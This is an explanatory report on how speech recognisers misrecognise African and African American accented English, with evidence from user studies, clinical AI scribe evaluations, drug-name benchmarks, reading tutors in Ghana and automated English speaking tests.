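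Developers can also adapt the system to the speaker. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification* (Garg, Huo and colleagues, 2023), Google researchers trained software to detect African American English and used it, along with rough location data, to select about 8.4 million voice queries. Another model transcribed the queries, and the researchers fine-tuned a recogniser on the transcribed queries. Its WER on African American English fell from 6.5% to 6.0%, while its WER on mainstream American English stayed at 5.2%. The gap shrank from 1.3 to 0.8 percentage points, which Google presents as a 38.5% reduction in the relative disparity. On queries from large cities, it shrank only from 2.3 to 2.0 points.

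Accommodation could limit this method. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that people whom a system often misrecognises may slow down or shift towards the speech it handles better. Their voice queries then capture how they talk to devices. The software may not identify these queries as African American English, and training a recogniser on them would do little to help it handle the person's normal speech. Error rates measured on such queries could also be lower than they would be if everyone spoke naturally.

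### How errors and adjustments feel

Mengesha and colleagues asked 30 African Americans to record their experiences with voice technology over two weeks, in short videos and written answers. Twenty-eight said they changed how they talked to get different results. That share can't be applied to African Americans in general, because the researchers selected people who already believed that the way they spoke caused errors.

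The diaries are more useful for understanding how people react. Errors left 23 participants frustrated, 15 angry and 10 anxious. Having to change their speech bothered 20 and frustrated 16, but made only five self-conscious. Asked whether they changed their speech because the technology didn't understand people from their racial group, 15 agreed, nine disagreed and four were neutral.

Most participants blamed the technology, saying, for example, that it wasn't designed to handle accents and slang. Only five blamed the way they had spoken. These results don't support the suggestion in the paper's discussion that participants blamed their race rather than the system.

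The diaries included no white participants, so they can't show whether errors affect Black users more than white users. Wenzel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, an experiment with 54 Black and 54 white people. Each joined a video call and made spoken requests to what seemed to be a new voice assistant. The researchers played replies they had chosen in advance, so nobody's accent could affect the number of errors.

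Researchers randomly assigned people to an assistant that got either five in 14 or one in 14 of its replies wrong (35.7% or 7.1%). In the version with more errors, a request for Lionel Richie's "Hello" produced Adele's song of the same name.

Black participants for whom the assistant made more errors were more self-conscious, had lower self-esteem and were in a less positive mood than those for whom it made fewer. They also rated the assistant lower, at 4.46 on average compared with 5.30. White participants rated the assistant slightly higher when it made more errors, 5.06 compared with 4.77, but this difference was not statistically significant. Errors also seemed to lower White participants' self-esteem, though by less.

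Wenzel and colleagues interpret the errors as microaggressions, small everyday slights that can be unintentional. Someone who has often been asked to repeat themselves may experience a device's error as another such slight. Because error rates were assigned at random, the study is good evidence that identical errors can affect the two groups differently, at least briefly. But the size of the difference is uncertain, because each combination of race and error rate had only about 27 people.

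The higher error rate may also be unrealistic. The researchers based it on Koenecke and colleagues' figure for Black speakers, which is the percentage of wrong words, not of failed requests. An assistant can often carry out a request despite a wrong word, but sometimes a single wrong word makes the request fail.

### Ordinary skill or unpaid labour

One of the older adults compared talking to Google Home with everyday code-switching, saying, "We do it all the time". On this view, adjusting one's speech to the listener is an ordinary skill. Most people speak differently to a child, a manager and an old friend, and the 53 people in the Alexa study also changed their speech. Harrington and colleagues want designers to treat decades of practice in code-switching as a strength, but they object to devices that require code-switching.

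Liang and Wassink call the same behaviour "invisible labor". They include the time people spend repeating themselves and the effort of suppressing their usual dialect and staying calm when a device keeps failing. WER doesn't measure any of this, because the last transcript may be perfect even if the command took three attempts and an accent the speaker uses only for the phone.

Changing how they talk to machines may also teach people that their natural speech is wrong. "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," one Atlanta participant said. A Navajo speaker in Tucson described always looking for their own mistake, despite knowing that the fault wasn't theirs. But self-blame seems to be a minority response, since 27.4% of Liang and Wassink's participants felt self-conscious and five of the 30 diary keepers blamed themselves. The experiment with the staged assistant links errors to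 lower self-esteem, but it didn't test the effect of changing one's speech.

Someone can be good at changing their speech and still find it unfair to have to. Changing it for another person may bring closeness or approval, but changing it for a phone may only get the speaker what other users get without the effort. Accent norms in schools and accent-changing software in call centres raise a similar question about who should adapt.

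Better feedback would reduce the speaker's work. One diary keeper, whose phone had called the wrong person, wanted it to say the name aloud before dialling. In *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) interviewed 16 people, most of whom identified with more than one language or culture. They suggest that devices should take the blame for errors, and cite earlier evidence that people rate an assistant more favourably when it recognises and repairs its mistakes. An apology might reduce self-blame, but the speaker also needs to know which word to correct.

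### How far this applies to speakers from Africa

None of these user studies reports separate results for people from Africa. The diary study, the Google Home study and the recordings of imagined conversations included only Black Americans. Liang and Wassink also surveyed Hispanic, Creole and Native American communities, but the conclusions about why people change their speech and how they feel about it come mainly from data on African Americans. *It's not a representation of me* (Michel, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) included African-accented English, but it examined how well synthetic voices reproduce accents, not how people adapt to recognition errors.

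African speakers probably also repeat themselves and slow down, because many kinds of speakers do both, but they may not shift dialect as some African Americans do. African Americans who code-switch have often used two varieties of English for years, while a Ghanaian who learned English at school may have only one accent in English. Imitating an American accent from television could produce a mixture that a recogniser handles no better. A Kenyan who usually mixes Swahili and English could leave out the Swahili words, which might reduce errors but would also change what the speaker can comfortably say.

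Speakers may also differ in how they feel about changing their speech. Harrington and colleagues cite studies in which non-native speakers used standard English with voice assistants to practise it or to present themselves as upwardly mobile. Some Africans who speak English as a second language may also find the practice useful. Someone who grew up speaking Nigerian English might find changing their speech as frustrating as many of the American participants did.

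## Consequences in healthcare

A doctor who dictates a note can see a wrong word on the screen and repeat or type it, but a patient usually can't correct the transcript of a consultation because only the clinic sees it. The harm that recognition errors can do in a hospital therefore depends on whose speech the software misrecognises and who reads the result.

### Dictation and automatic notes

In dictation, the clinician speaks the note and the software types it. An ambient scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note from it. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. A recogniser transcribes the conversation, and other software labels who said what. A large language model then turns the labelled transcript into a structured note covering what the patient reported, what the clinician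 found, the assessment and the plan. The hospital's record system may use that note for prescriptions, billing and later decisions about treatment.

The language model writes the note mainly from the transcript, so errors in the transcript carry over. Suppose the Lagos doctor says "fifteen milligrams" and the transcript reads "fifty". If she is dictating, she can catch the error when she reads the text. An AI scribe puts the wrong dose in the plan and leaves out most of the conversation around it, so she has less to check the number against. If she signs the note, the prescription may be for fifty milligrams. A pharmacist who knows the usual dose might query it, but a doctor who opens the record next year will probably take it as fact.

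The number of dose errors that reach patients depends partly on how many people check the notes. As an invented example, suppose 5% of notes contain a wrong dose, the doctor catches nine in ten of these, and the pharmacist catches eight in ten of the rest. One patient in 1,000 then gets the wrong dose. If an unfamiliar accent raises the share of wrong notes to 20%, and a hurried doctor catches only seven in ten, the number rises to 12 in 1,000. In a small clinic with no pharmacist, where the nurse who signs the note also hands out the tablets, it rises to 60 in 1,000 if the nurse catches as many errors as the hurried doctor. The same recogniser can therefore be much more dangerous in one clinic than in another.

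### Few clinicians and records in English

Hospitals in Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and Uganda mostly keep their records in English, even when the doctor and patient speak another language. When a speech recogniser mistranscribes their English, staff can't solve the problem by dictating in Yoruba or Luganda, which most systems transcribe even less accurately.

Clinicians also have little time. Tobi Olatunji began building software for African hospital records before he founded Intron. TechCabal (2023) reports that the project ran into trouble because doctors with too many patients couldn't type fast enough to make electronic records worthwhile. The shortage of clinicians is a good reason to want a voice tool, but it also leaves less time to check what the tool writes. Jaiswal and colleagues make the same point about India, where a doctor in a government hospital may see more than 200 outpatients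 a day for about two minutes each.

For *Implementation Readiness and Adoption of AI-Enabled Voice Electronic Medical Records*, Desalegn, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected written answers from 43 health workers in Ethiopia, more than half of whom were administrators, IT staff or public health experts. Many hoped voice-based records would let them type less and look at patients more. They also worried about power cuts, privacy and software that would mishear local accents. A radiologist who mixes Amharic and English expected to "spend more time fixing errors" if the system didn't understand both. These answers are expectations rather than experience, because the respondents weren't judging a particular product.

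The problem also affects doctors and patients outside Africa. A Nigerian doctor in Manchester may dictate with the same accent she had in Lagos, to software that her hospital chose because it worked for most of the staff. In Houston, a doctor may understand a Ghanaian patient perfectly while the AI scribe mistranscribes him. Only the doctor can then correct the note, and she has to do it from memory.

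### Error rates on clinical speech

The medical part of AfriSpeech-MultiBench has nearly 30 hours of recordings. Most of the clips are of people reading clinical texts aloud. There are also some acted medical conversations and a set of about 25 Nigerian doctor-patient consultations. Ashungafac and colleagues report these word error rates (WERs), in percent:

| System | Read clinical text | Nigerian consultations |
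|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 28.54 | 30.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.66 | 27.30 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 32.59 | 31.76 |
| Azure | 32.90 | 26.17 |
| Google Chirp 3 | 39.60 | 38.57 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 42.22 | 30.08 |
| Sahara, first version | 19.20 | 29.10 |
| Sahara V2 | 15.24 | 18.51 |

Most leading general systems get 26% to 32% on the consultations. Another table in the same paper gives slightly different figures for some systems, including 29.17% for Azure and 18.09% for Sahara V2, but Sahara V2's ranking doesn't change.

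The first version of Sahara made far fewer errors than the general systems on read text, but on the consultations it did only slightly better than Amazon's system and worse than Azure and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on African speech evidently doesn't guarantee good results in a consultation. Sahara V2 did much better on the consultations, although Intron made both the system and the test.

Twenty-five conversations is also a small sample, so one bad microphone or one doctor with an unusual voice could move every score in the column. Ashungafac and colleagues call the conversations simulated, while *Afrispeech Semantics* (2026) describes the same collection as real remote consultations. If they took place over a phone or video link, poor sound could explain some of the errors. No American or British doctors recorded matching consultations, so the scores can't separate the effect of accent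 from that of medical vocabulary.

### Drug names and the overall error rate

WER counts every word equally, so a recogniser that gets 19 words right in a 20-word sentence has a WER of 5%, even if the word it missed is the only drug name.

Afonja, Olatunji and colleagues (2024), in *Performant ASR Models for Medical Entities in Accented Speech*, measured this difference on 2,844 clinical clips from AfriSpeech-200, in 93 accents. Amazon software picked out the medical terms in each correct transcript. The researchers then searched the recogniser's output for the one-, two- or three-word sequence that most resembled each term, so that "dikod sin" would be compared with "digoxin". From these pairs they calculated a WER for medical terms alone. They also counted how many terms the recogniser had spelled exactly right. The table shows some of the results, in percent:

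| System | WER, all words | WER, medical terms | Medication terms exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large | 37.3 | 45.4 | 42.5 |
| Azure | 44.2 | 49.1 | 61.1 |
| Google's medical service | 52.7 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| Whisper-medium | 39.2 | 48.7 | 34.3 |
| Whisper-medium, trained on general African speech | 53.2 | 71.1 | 11.4 |
| Whisper-medium, trained on general and clinical African speech | 24.1 | 36.5 | 73.1 |

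A hospital that chose by WER would have picked Whisper-large over Azure, even though Whisper-large was worse at transcribing drug names. Google's medical service made the most errors overall of the three but was the best on medical terms, presumably because its developers had concentrated on them. Whisper-large did much better on parts of the body than on drug names, getting 71.7% exactly right. Words like "heart" and "liver" are more common than "spironolactone" in the web recordings it was trained on.

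Accent and rarity together make drug names hard to recognise. A recogniser can often work out an unfamiliar pronunciation of "heart" from the words around it, but context seldom shows which of several drugs a doctor means. As in the earlier AfriSpeech-200 experiments, further training of Whisper-medium helped only when it included clinical speech, and even the best model missed more than a quarter of the medication terms. These systems date from 2024 or earlier, and AfriSpeech-MultiBench doesn't score drug names separately, so it can't show how much newer systems have improved at recognising them.

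An exact-match score is also a poor measure of how dangerous an error is. "Quinidan" for "quinidine" counts as a failure, but any doctor would know what it meant. Afonja and colleagues worry more about swaps such as "renal" for "adrenal" or "hyper-" for "hypo-". "Hypertension" and "hypotension" differ by only a few letters but have opposite meanings, and either would look correct on the page. A recogniser that always produced real words could therefore be harder to check than one that produced gibberish.

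### Conversations, speakers and summaries

*Afrispeech-Dialog* (Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2025) also tested the later steps of a scribe. The collection has 20 acted medical conversations and 29 general ones. For the medical ones, clinical experts wrote cards describing a patient's illness and history. Only the person playing the patient saw the card, so the person playing the doctor had to ask about the illness and history.

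Whisper-large-v3 had a word error rate of 23.81% on the medical conversations and 19.19% on the general ones. Sanni and colleagues suspect that medical jargon and the many numbers made the medical conversations harder to transcribe. AfriSpeech-MultiBench reports a lower rate for the same system on the medical conversations, 17.22%, perhaps because the two teams prepared the audio or the transcripts differently.

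The software had even more trouble working out who was speaking. Three programs missed the speaker or named the wrong one 12% to 20% of the time in the general conversations and 31% to 58% of the time in the medical ones. Only nine medical recordings had the time stamps needed for this test, so the exact figures are unreliable. The likely reason for the difference is that doctors ask short questions and patients give short answers, whatever their accents, so the speaker changes more often. By the collection's averages, the speaker changed about every five seconds in the medical conversations and every 20 seconds in the general ones.

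Attributing speech to the wrong person can do harm even if every word is transcribed correctly. If a patient says "I stopped the tablets" and the software attributes the sentence to the doctor, the note could record it as medical advice.

Finally, nine language models summarised the medical conversations, once from a human transcript and once from Whisper's. OpenAI's o1 model then scored each summary against the human transcript, on criteria such as the diagnosis, the treatment plan and invented facts. The average score fell only slightly with Whisper's transcripts, from 67.4% to 65.3%. One version of Llama lost seven points, while two other models scored slightly higher with Whisper's transcripts.

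Two points is surprisingly little for transcripts with about one error in every four words. Many of the errors must have been in words that don't matter to a summary. A language model can also repair some of them, for example by changing "my area" to "malaria" when the patient has fever and chills. But the score is too coarse to show whether the summaries were safe, because a wrong dose would affect only one or two of the six things that o1 graded. And a model that repairs "dikod sin" by guessing will sometimes write the correctly spelled name of the wrong drug.

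### Testing scribes on accented speech

Most published evaluations of scribes have used English-speaking patients in simple consultations, according to *Beyond Time Saved*. The main exception so far comes from the American health service for military veterans. In that study, covered in UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 commercial scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five acted visits. NEJM Clinician reports that two of the visits included accented speech. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

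The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was largest with background noise, where the clinicians scored 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes scored 20.3, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*. The scribes also performed less consistently than the clinicians with non-native English speakers, according to TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*. But two recordings can't represent the world's accents, and the reports don't identify either accent as African. No published study appears to have tested these tools on African-born clinicians or patients abroad.

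In African consultations, language mixing may cause more trouble than accent. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon in Nairobi, used a foreign AI scribe for months. In *The 3-question test African health AI fails quite often*, Okumu (2026) recalls that when a mother switched between Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi slang that mixes Swahili and English, the scribe produced a confident transcript that was "almost entirely wrong". This is one doctor's experience, told in an opinion piece, but other evidence points the same way. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that summaries were worse for patients who switched languages, but did not differ by age, background or level of education. In South Africa, the nonprofit Audere runs a sexual health chatbot that young people can talk to. In its field tests with South African accents, switching into Zulu was the leading source of transcription errors, according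 to Gibson (2026) in *Intron brings natural African language mixing to voice AI*.

A chatbot may answer a mistranscribed question before any clinician has read the transcript, and if the answer is fluent, the user may not notice that it addresses the wrong question. The older Americans whom Google Home misunderstood could at least tell that it hadn't answered their questions about diabetes.

### Wrong records and injured patients

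Errors in scribes' notes are common. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 565 notes that three commercial products wrote from 142 British, American and scripted consultations. They used AI models to propose possible errors and two other models to try to refute each one. They found errors in 24.8% of the notes, excluding invented names and dates, which a patient's existing record would normally supply. Other estimates are higher, and *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites a study in which 70% of draft notes contained at least one error. Researchers disagree about what to count as an error, so these figures aren't directly comparable.

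Better speech recognition would not prevent all of these errors. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the clinician mentioned a treatment and then retracted the statement, but two products recorded the treatment as given. An American doctor told TechTarget that when a patient said she could try to eat more meat, the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian. These errors could have come from perfect transcripts, so a hospital can't tell from its error reports how much an accent contributed without checking the recording.

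Some errors by AI scribes have reached patients' records. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch, the patients' watchdog in England, found scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter, though nothing links her case to an accent.

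A wrong record does not always lead to injury, and no published case appears to trace an injury to software that misrecognised an African accent. But such a case would be hard to document. Someone would have to notice the injury, connect it to the note, compare the note with a recording that the clinic may not have kept, and conclude that the accent caused the error. If the doctor signed the note, the hospital may treat the error as hers. *AI Scribes*, a recent commentary, calls for researchers to start measuring harm systematically. Until they do, nobody can quantify the risk for African speakers or anyone else.

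Official guidance relies mostly on clinicians to catch errors. NHS England expects a clinician to review a scribe's output before it becomes part of a patient's care, according to *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*. Stanciuc reports that 27 scribes are in use and that none is regulated as a medical device. Clinicians may have a lot to correct. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of earlier studies, reports WERs of 7.4% for general dictation, about 25% in mental health settings and 71% for emergency department notes. A busy doctor may not have time to check every word. Requiring every clinician to review the output also creates more work for those whose accents, or whose patients' accents, produce more errors. Okumu objects to leaving the local clinician solely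 responsible for a tool's failures.

### Time saved and the cost of having no tool

A bad note from an AI scribe may still be better than the note a hospital would otherwise have. The best African evidence for this comes from Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* compared a scribe's uncorrected notes with clinicians' handwritten notes from 49 real consultations there. The scribe's notes were better in 48 cases and equal in one, averaging 4.9 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for the handwritten notes. Invented facts, omissions and other serious errors were at least five times as common in the handwritten notes.

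The two studies compared scribes with different kinds of notes, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the American one. The American clinicians wrote their notes from recordings, for a study, while the South African clinicians were treating patients at the time. For a crowded hospital, the handwritten note is the more relevant comparison. Sanni and colleagues' results also tend to favour the AI, since clinical experts rated GPT-4o's summaries of the acted conversations above those written by other experts. But 49 consultations are too few to rule out rare, dangerous errors. Even if a particular error never occurred in them, its true rate could be as high as about 6%.

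Measured time savings are modest. Pennic's *AI Scribes Deliver Modest EHR Time Savings Across 5 Major Health Systems* (2026) reports that American clinicians who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. Intron claims a much larger saving. According to TechCabal's *Nigerian AI startup Intron Health raises $1.6 million* (2024), the company says its software cut the time to produce a radiology report at University College Hospital in Ibadan from 48 hours to 20 minutes. That could be true if reports used to wait for a typist, but then most of the time saved was waiting time, not work time.

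Intron's tools have spread well beyond Ibadan. Techpoint Africa lists clinics in Lagos and Abuja, a hospital network in Uganda and a national rollout of voice-driven records in Rwanda. It also reports that Sahara is 92% accurate on medical terms, even with heavy accents. This figure is hard to reconcile with Intron's own benchmark, where the first Sahara made 19 errors per hundred words of clinical text, unless it was much better at medical terms than at ordinary words. Independent measurements from these hospitals would be more useful than another benchmark.

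Whether dictation saves time depends on the error rate and on how fast the doctor types. A 200-word note might take a minute and a half to dictate, plus five seconds to fix each error. At GPT-4o's 28.54% error rate on read clinical text, the doctor would have 57 errors to fix and would need a little over six minutes in all. At Sahara V2's 15.24%, she would need about four. Typing the same note at 20 words a minute would take ten minutes, so either system would save her time. At 40 words a minute, typing would take five minutes, so GPT-4o would slow her down. Dictation isn't always faster even for speakers whom recognisers handle well. The review of clinical speech recognition cites controlled experiments in which it slowed documentation by 16% to 18% compared with typing.

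The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that the doctor notices every error. A doctor in Ibadan who types slowly would gain the most from dictation, but may also have the least time to check the transcript. She could reduce the risk by typing the drug and dose, or choosing them from a list, and dictating everything else. She would then enter only a few words per patient by hand, and these are the words that recognisers are most likely to get wrong and that a pharmacist is most likely to act on.

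## Consequences in education

Schools and universities use speech recognition to caption lectures, coach reading, correct pronunciation and score spoken English. In all of these uses except captioning, the software assesses the student's speech, so a recognition error can look like the student's mistake.

The main benchmark for African-accented English, AfriSpeech-MultiBench, doesn't cover education. Ashungafac and colleagues chose seven domains for it: finance, law, medicine, general dialogue, call centres, names and invented text. AfriVox-v2 has an education category with 3.74 hours of speech, but in other languages spoken in Africa, such as Hausa and Zulu. Awobade and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash had a word error rate (WER) of 31.36% in that category and 32.82% on general material, so educational subjects don't seem especially hard to transcribe. This is uncertain, because a language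 model sorted the clips by subject, and people who checked a sample found that only 42% of its labels were right.

### Lecture captions

When a speech recogniser handles a lecturer's accent badly, the captions can be wrong. Hearing students may notice the errors, but deaf students may have nothing to check the captions against.

The closest evidence on African lecturers comes from Weilinghoff, whose Nigerian and Scottish recordings included class lessons. In his regression, lessons had significantly higher word error rates than broadcast discussions, after accounting for recording quality and the number of speakers. That result combines both countries and includes only about five lessons from each, because each country's 60 recordings were divided among 12 categories. Across all categories, Whisper-large-v3's word error rate was three percentage points higher for the Nigerian recordings,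 but the effect of country was not significant.

A 50-minute lecture at 130 words a minute has 6,500 words. If the three-point difference is real, a Nigerian lecturer's captions would contain about 195 more errors than a Scottish colleague's. At five seconds per correction, fixing them would take her an extra 16 minutes. With the smallest version of Whisper, the difference was 22 points, which would mean 1,430 more errors and two extra hours of corrections. A university that saves money on captioning could therefore shift much of the work onto some of its staff.

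### Separating age from accent

Reading software has to recognise children's speech, which is hard in any accent because children have shorter vocal tracts than adults and their pronunciation is still developing. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap*, a summary of earlier research, puts the WER of leading systems at about 5% for adults, 11–18% for children in general and up to 35% for children aged four to six. By about 12 or 13, children are usually as easy to recognise as adults.

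Comparing children with other children shows how much accent might add. The Learning Agency's *How Speech Recognition Systems Struggle with Children's Voices* gives these WERs, in percent, for English speech transcribed by Whisper's large version 2, before and after further training:

| Speakers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, native | 5 | 4 |
| American children, reading aloud | 7 | 2 |
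| Chinese children | 29 | 14 |
| Italian children | 35 | 4 |
| German children | 78 | 31 |

Age can't easily explain why the Italian children's rate was five times the American children's. But the groups come from different collections, and the German figure is so high that something besides accent probably raised it. None of the children were African. A cleaner test would have Ghanaian and American adults and children read the same passage in the same conditions, so researchers could measure the effects of age and accent separately.

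### Scoring reading in Ghana

Teachers often measure reading by the number of words a pupil reads correctly in a minute:

words correct per minute = (words in the passage − errors) × 60 / seconds taken

Assessing oral reading normally requires a trained person to listen to one pupil at a time. *Supporting Literacy Assessment in West Africa* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2023) tested whether software could do it for pupils at a network of schools in Ghana. The study selected 60 recordings with good sound and a complete story from those of 162 pupils aged 13 to 18. Whisper's word error rate on these was 13.5%, compared with 10.2% on 45 recordings of American children aged about 8 to 12.

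The gap of 3.3 points is small, but it doesn't measure the effect of accent alone. The Ghanaians were recorded in classrooms, where background noise may have added errors. They were also older than the Americans, which should have made their voices easier to recognise. The study therefore provides little evidence about how accurately Whisper would transcribe a seven-year-old in Accra.

The researchers then calculated reading scores by comparing Whisper's transcripts with the original stories. These scores averaged 110 words per minute, compared with 113 from human raters, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96. Each pupil's two scores differed by an average of five words per minute.

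Scores close to those of human raters are good enough for many surveys of reading, but they don't show that the software identified the right errors. Suppose a pupil reads a 117-word passage in 60 seconds and makes eight errors, for a score of 109 correct words per minute. If the software misses five of those errors and marks eight correctly read words as wrong, it counts 11 errors and gives a score of 106. The score is nearly right, although the pupil read eight of those 11 words correctly. A pupil who also makes eight errors but takes 90 seconds scores 73, so reading speed can affect the score far more than the software's mistakes do. Software that measures time accurately can therefore produce scores close to those of human raters even if it often misclassifies individual words.

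A reading tutor that corrects pupils word by word needs more accurate judgments than a survey does. Henkel and colleagues don't report how many correctly read words were transcribed as wrong ones, but their examples show a difficult choice between a model that mishears correct words and one that erases pupils' mistakes. They also tested wav2vec 2.0, which relies more on sound than Whisper does and had a WER of 25.2%. It transcribed a Ghanaian pupil's "rushing" as "Russian" and "rock" as "rog", so a tutor based on it could have marked both words wrong. Whisper transcribed both correctly, but when the pupil said "he locked, he looked", it removed the slip, which wav2vec 2.0 had kept.

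Both results follow from how much a system relies on likely wording. Context helps Whisper recognise "rushing" in an unfamiliar accent, but it also leads Whisper to replace a child's misreading with the correct words. The Learning Agency's *ASR in Literacy* reports that accuracy falls when children read isolated words, because there is no surrounding text to help, and that judging single sounds is harder still. A tutor for beginners must judge single sounds, and for a child with a Ghanaian accent it must also distinguish a reading error from a normal local pronunciation.

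Some recent African projects are training recognisers to assess children's reading, but not in English. *Digitization of early grade reading assessments in Tanzania using voice AI* describes models trained on Kiswahili-speaking children reading letter sounds, syllables and invented words. ADEA's *How artificial intelligence is shaping foundational learning assessments in Africa* mentions early work on automatic reading checks in South Africa, Morocco and Tanzania, as part of pilots in local languages.

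### A reading tutor in the classroom

*Improving Child Literacy in Africa* (Korsah, Mostow and colleagues, 2010) examined whether children in Ghana learned more with a software tutor. The tutor displayed a story, used speech recognition to follow the child's reading, and offered help after a long pause, a skipped word or a severe misreading. The paper reported results for 89 children from a private school, a public school and an informal programme for children who had never attended formal school.

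The researchers randomly assigned half the children to use the tutor for nine weeks while the rest had only their usual lessons. The table shows average scores, in words read correctly per minute:

| School | Start, with tutor | Start, without | Gain, with tutor | Gain, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 122.0 | 99.2 | 8.6 | 21.5 |
| Public | 65.8 | 26.2 | 61.4 | 23.4 |
| Informal | 18.6 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 5.1 |

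The difference in gains was statistically significant for the public school and the informal programme, but not for the private school. The public-school result is hard to interpret because, despite random assignment, the pupils who got the tutor had started with scores more than twice as high as the others'. Korsah and colleagues found no significant correlation between starting scores and gains, but a group of about 30 pupils may be too small to reveal one.

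The gain of 61 words per minute in nine weeks is also suspiciously large. By the American norms in the paper, a typical pupil improves by 34 words per minute between the end of second grade and the end of fourth. In the next nine weeks, which overlapped with the school holiday, the same pupils went without the tutor and lost about 40 words per minute. Some of the changes may therefore reflect differences in the test passages or conditions.

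The trial didn't measure recognition accuracy, so it can't show how often the tutor rejected correctly read words. In an earlier pilot, the researchers saw no serious recognition problems, and children learned to repeat themselves when the tutor didn't recognise what they had read. The clearest accent problem was that the children struggled to understand the recorded instructions until the team re-recorded them in a Ghanaian accent. In a small pilot in Zambia, teachers sometimes corrected mispronunciations that the tutor had missed. A tutor that responds only to severe misreadings will miss more errors, but it should also interrupt fewer children because of their accents.

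### Pronunciation scoring

A pronunciation app scores a learner's accent, which a reading tutor should ignore. The app can use a speech recogniser to calculate how well the sound fits the word the learner was supposed to say. If the recogniser was trained on American and British speakers, the score measures how far the learner's pronunciation is from theirs.

In the earlier example of "leave" and "live", a model trained on other accents gave a Nigerian speaker's "leave" a sound score of 0.2. An app that turned that score into a mark would give the speaker 20%, even if every listener understood the word. Dictation software can use context to correct a misheard word, but an app that scores single words has no context. An app could also mark down pronunciations that nearly everyone around the learner uses, such as the common Nigerian ways of saying "this year".

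These examples show how such an app could fail, but they don't measure how often existing apps do. Okpala and colleagues, who study pronunciation teaching in Nigeria, call for research on the role of speech technology in pronunciation training. A useful study would compare an app's scores with how well Nigerian and foreign listeners understand the same recordings.

### Automated speaking tests

A low score from an app may discourage a learner, but a low score on an official English test can keep an applicant out of university or, where a government accepts the test, prevent them from getting a visa. People take the online English test from Duolingo, a language-learning company, mainly to apply for study. Michalowski, Cardwell and colleagues (2025), in *Duolingo English Test*, report that test takers gave admission to a school or university as their reason in 89% of sessions between July 2024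 and June 2025. In Ethiopia, the share with academic reasons was 97%.

The technical manual that Duolingo (2025) publishes explains how software scores longer spoken answers. It measures six qualities, and the manual gives an example of how it measures each:

- content, by how closely the meaning of the answer matches the question
- coherence, by a rating from a language model
- vocabulary, by the share of advanced words
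- grammar, by the complexity of the sentences
- fluency, by words per second
- pronunciation, by the recogniser's confidence in its own transcript

An unfamiliar accent could therefore lower a score more than once. If a Ghanaian applicant answers a question about disease and the recogniser writes "my area" for "malaria", the recogniser's low confidence may reduce the pronunciation score, and the wrong words may make the answer seem less relevant. An error could also raise the score if the wrong word happens to be an advanced one. The published examples don't give the weight of each measure, so nobody outside the company can calculate the effect from them.

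Duolingo compared the software's scores with those of human experts in 1,922 test sessions. The correlation was 0.84, almost the same as the 0.85 between two human ratings. Both correlations cover all test takers together, so they don't show whether the software agrees as closely with human raters when it scores African speakers.

A correlation this high could hide a serious disadvantage for a small group. Speaking scores on Duolingo's scale, which runs from 10 to 160, have a standard deviation of about 23. If the software gave 5% of test takers, spread across all levels of ability, ten points too few, the correlation with human ratings would fall from 0.84 to about 0.836, which still rounds to 0.84. But a drop from 110 to 100 would move an applicant from the 51st percentile to the 33rd. Human raters may also mark down an unfamiliar accent, in which case software that agreed with them would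 repeat their bias. Duolingo says it selects raters from varied countries and language backgrounds, which should reduce this risk.

Differences in average scores between language groups wouldn't settle the matter either. Michalowski and colleagues divide such a difference into two parts:

difference in scores = real difference in English ability + bias

They point out that some groups have studied English for longer or speak a first language more similar to it. Yoruba speakers could therefore score lower on average than Swedish speakers even on a fair test, but this doesn't show that the test is fair.

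Duolingo looks for bias by checking whether people with equal English proficiency but different backgrounds score differently on the same question. This is a sensible way to find an unfair question, but if proficiency is estimated from the test itself, the check can miss a problem that affects every spoken answer. If a recogniser took five points from Nigerian speakers on each speaking task, they would look slightly less proficient, and no single task would stand out.

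A more direct check would compare the software's scores by first language among speakers who got the same score from human raters. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, a 2026 study of another scoring system, shows why this check requires large groups.

That study had 130 recordings from speakers with ten first-language backgrounds, in groups of 4 to 20. Agreement between the automatic score and human fluency ratings ranged from 0.40 for the Taiwanese group to 0.94 for the Thai group, but the true Taiwanese figure could have been anywhere from −0.16 to 0.85. The researchers therefore make no claim that the system is fair or unfair to any group. The groups they name are all Asian. Duolingo could run a more informative study, since Ethiopia and South Africa each supplied more than 500 test sessions in a year, although it would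 probably have to pay people to rate many more sessions.

### Which English to teach and score

A pronunciation score depends on what counts as good pronunciation. Okpala and colleagues report that Nigerian schools still mostly teach British Received Pronunciation, which few people in Nigeria speak. They argue that this treats regular features of Nigerian English as errors and adds to linguistic insecurity, the feeling that one's own way of speaking is wrong. Some American users of voice assistants described a similar feeling.

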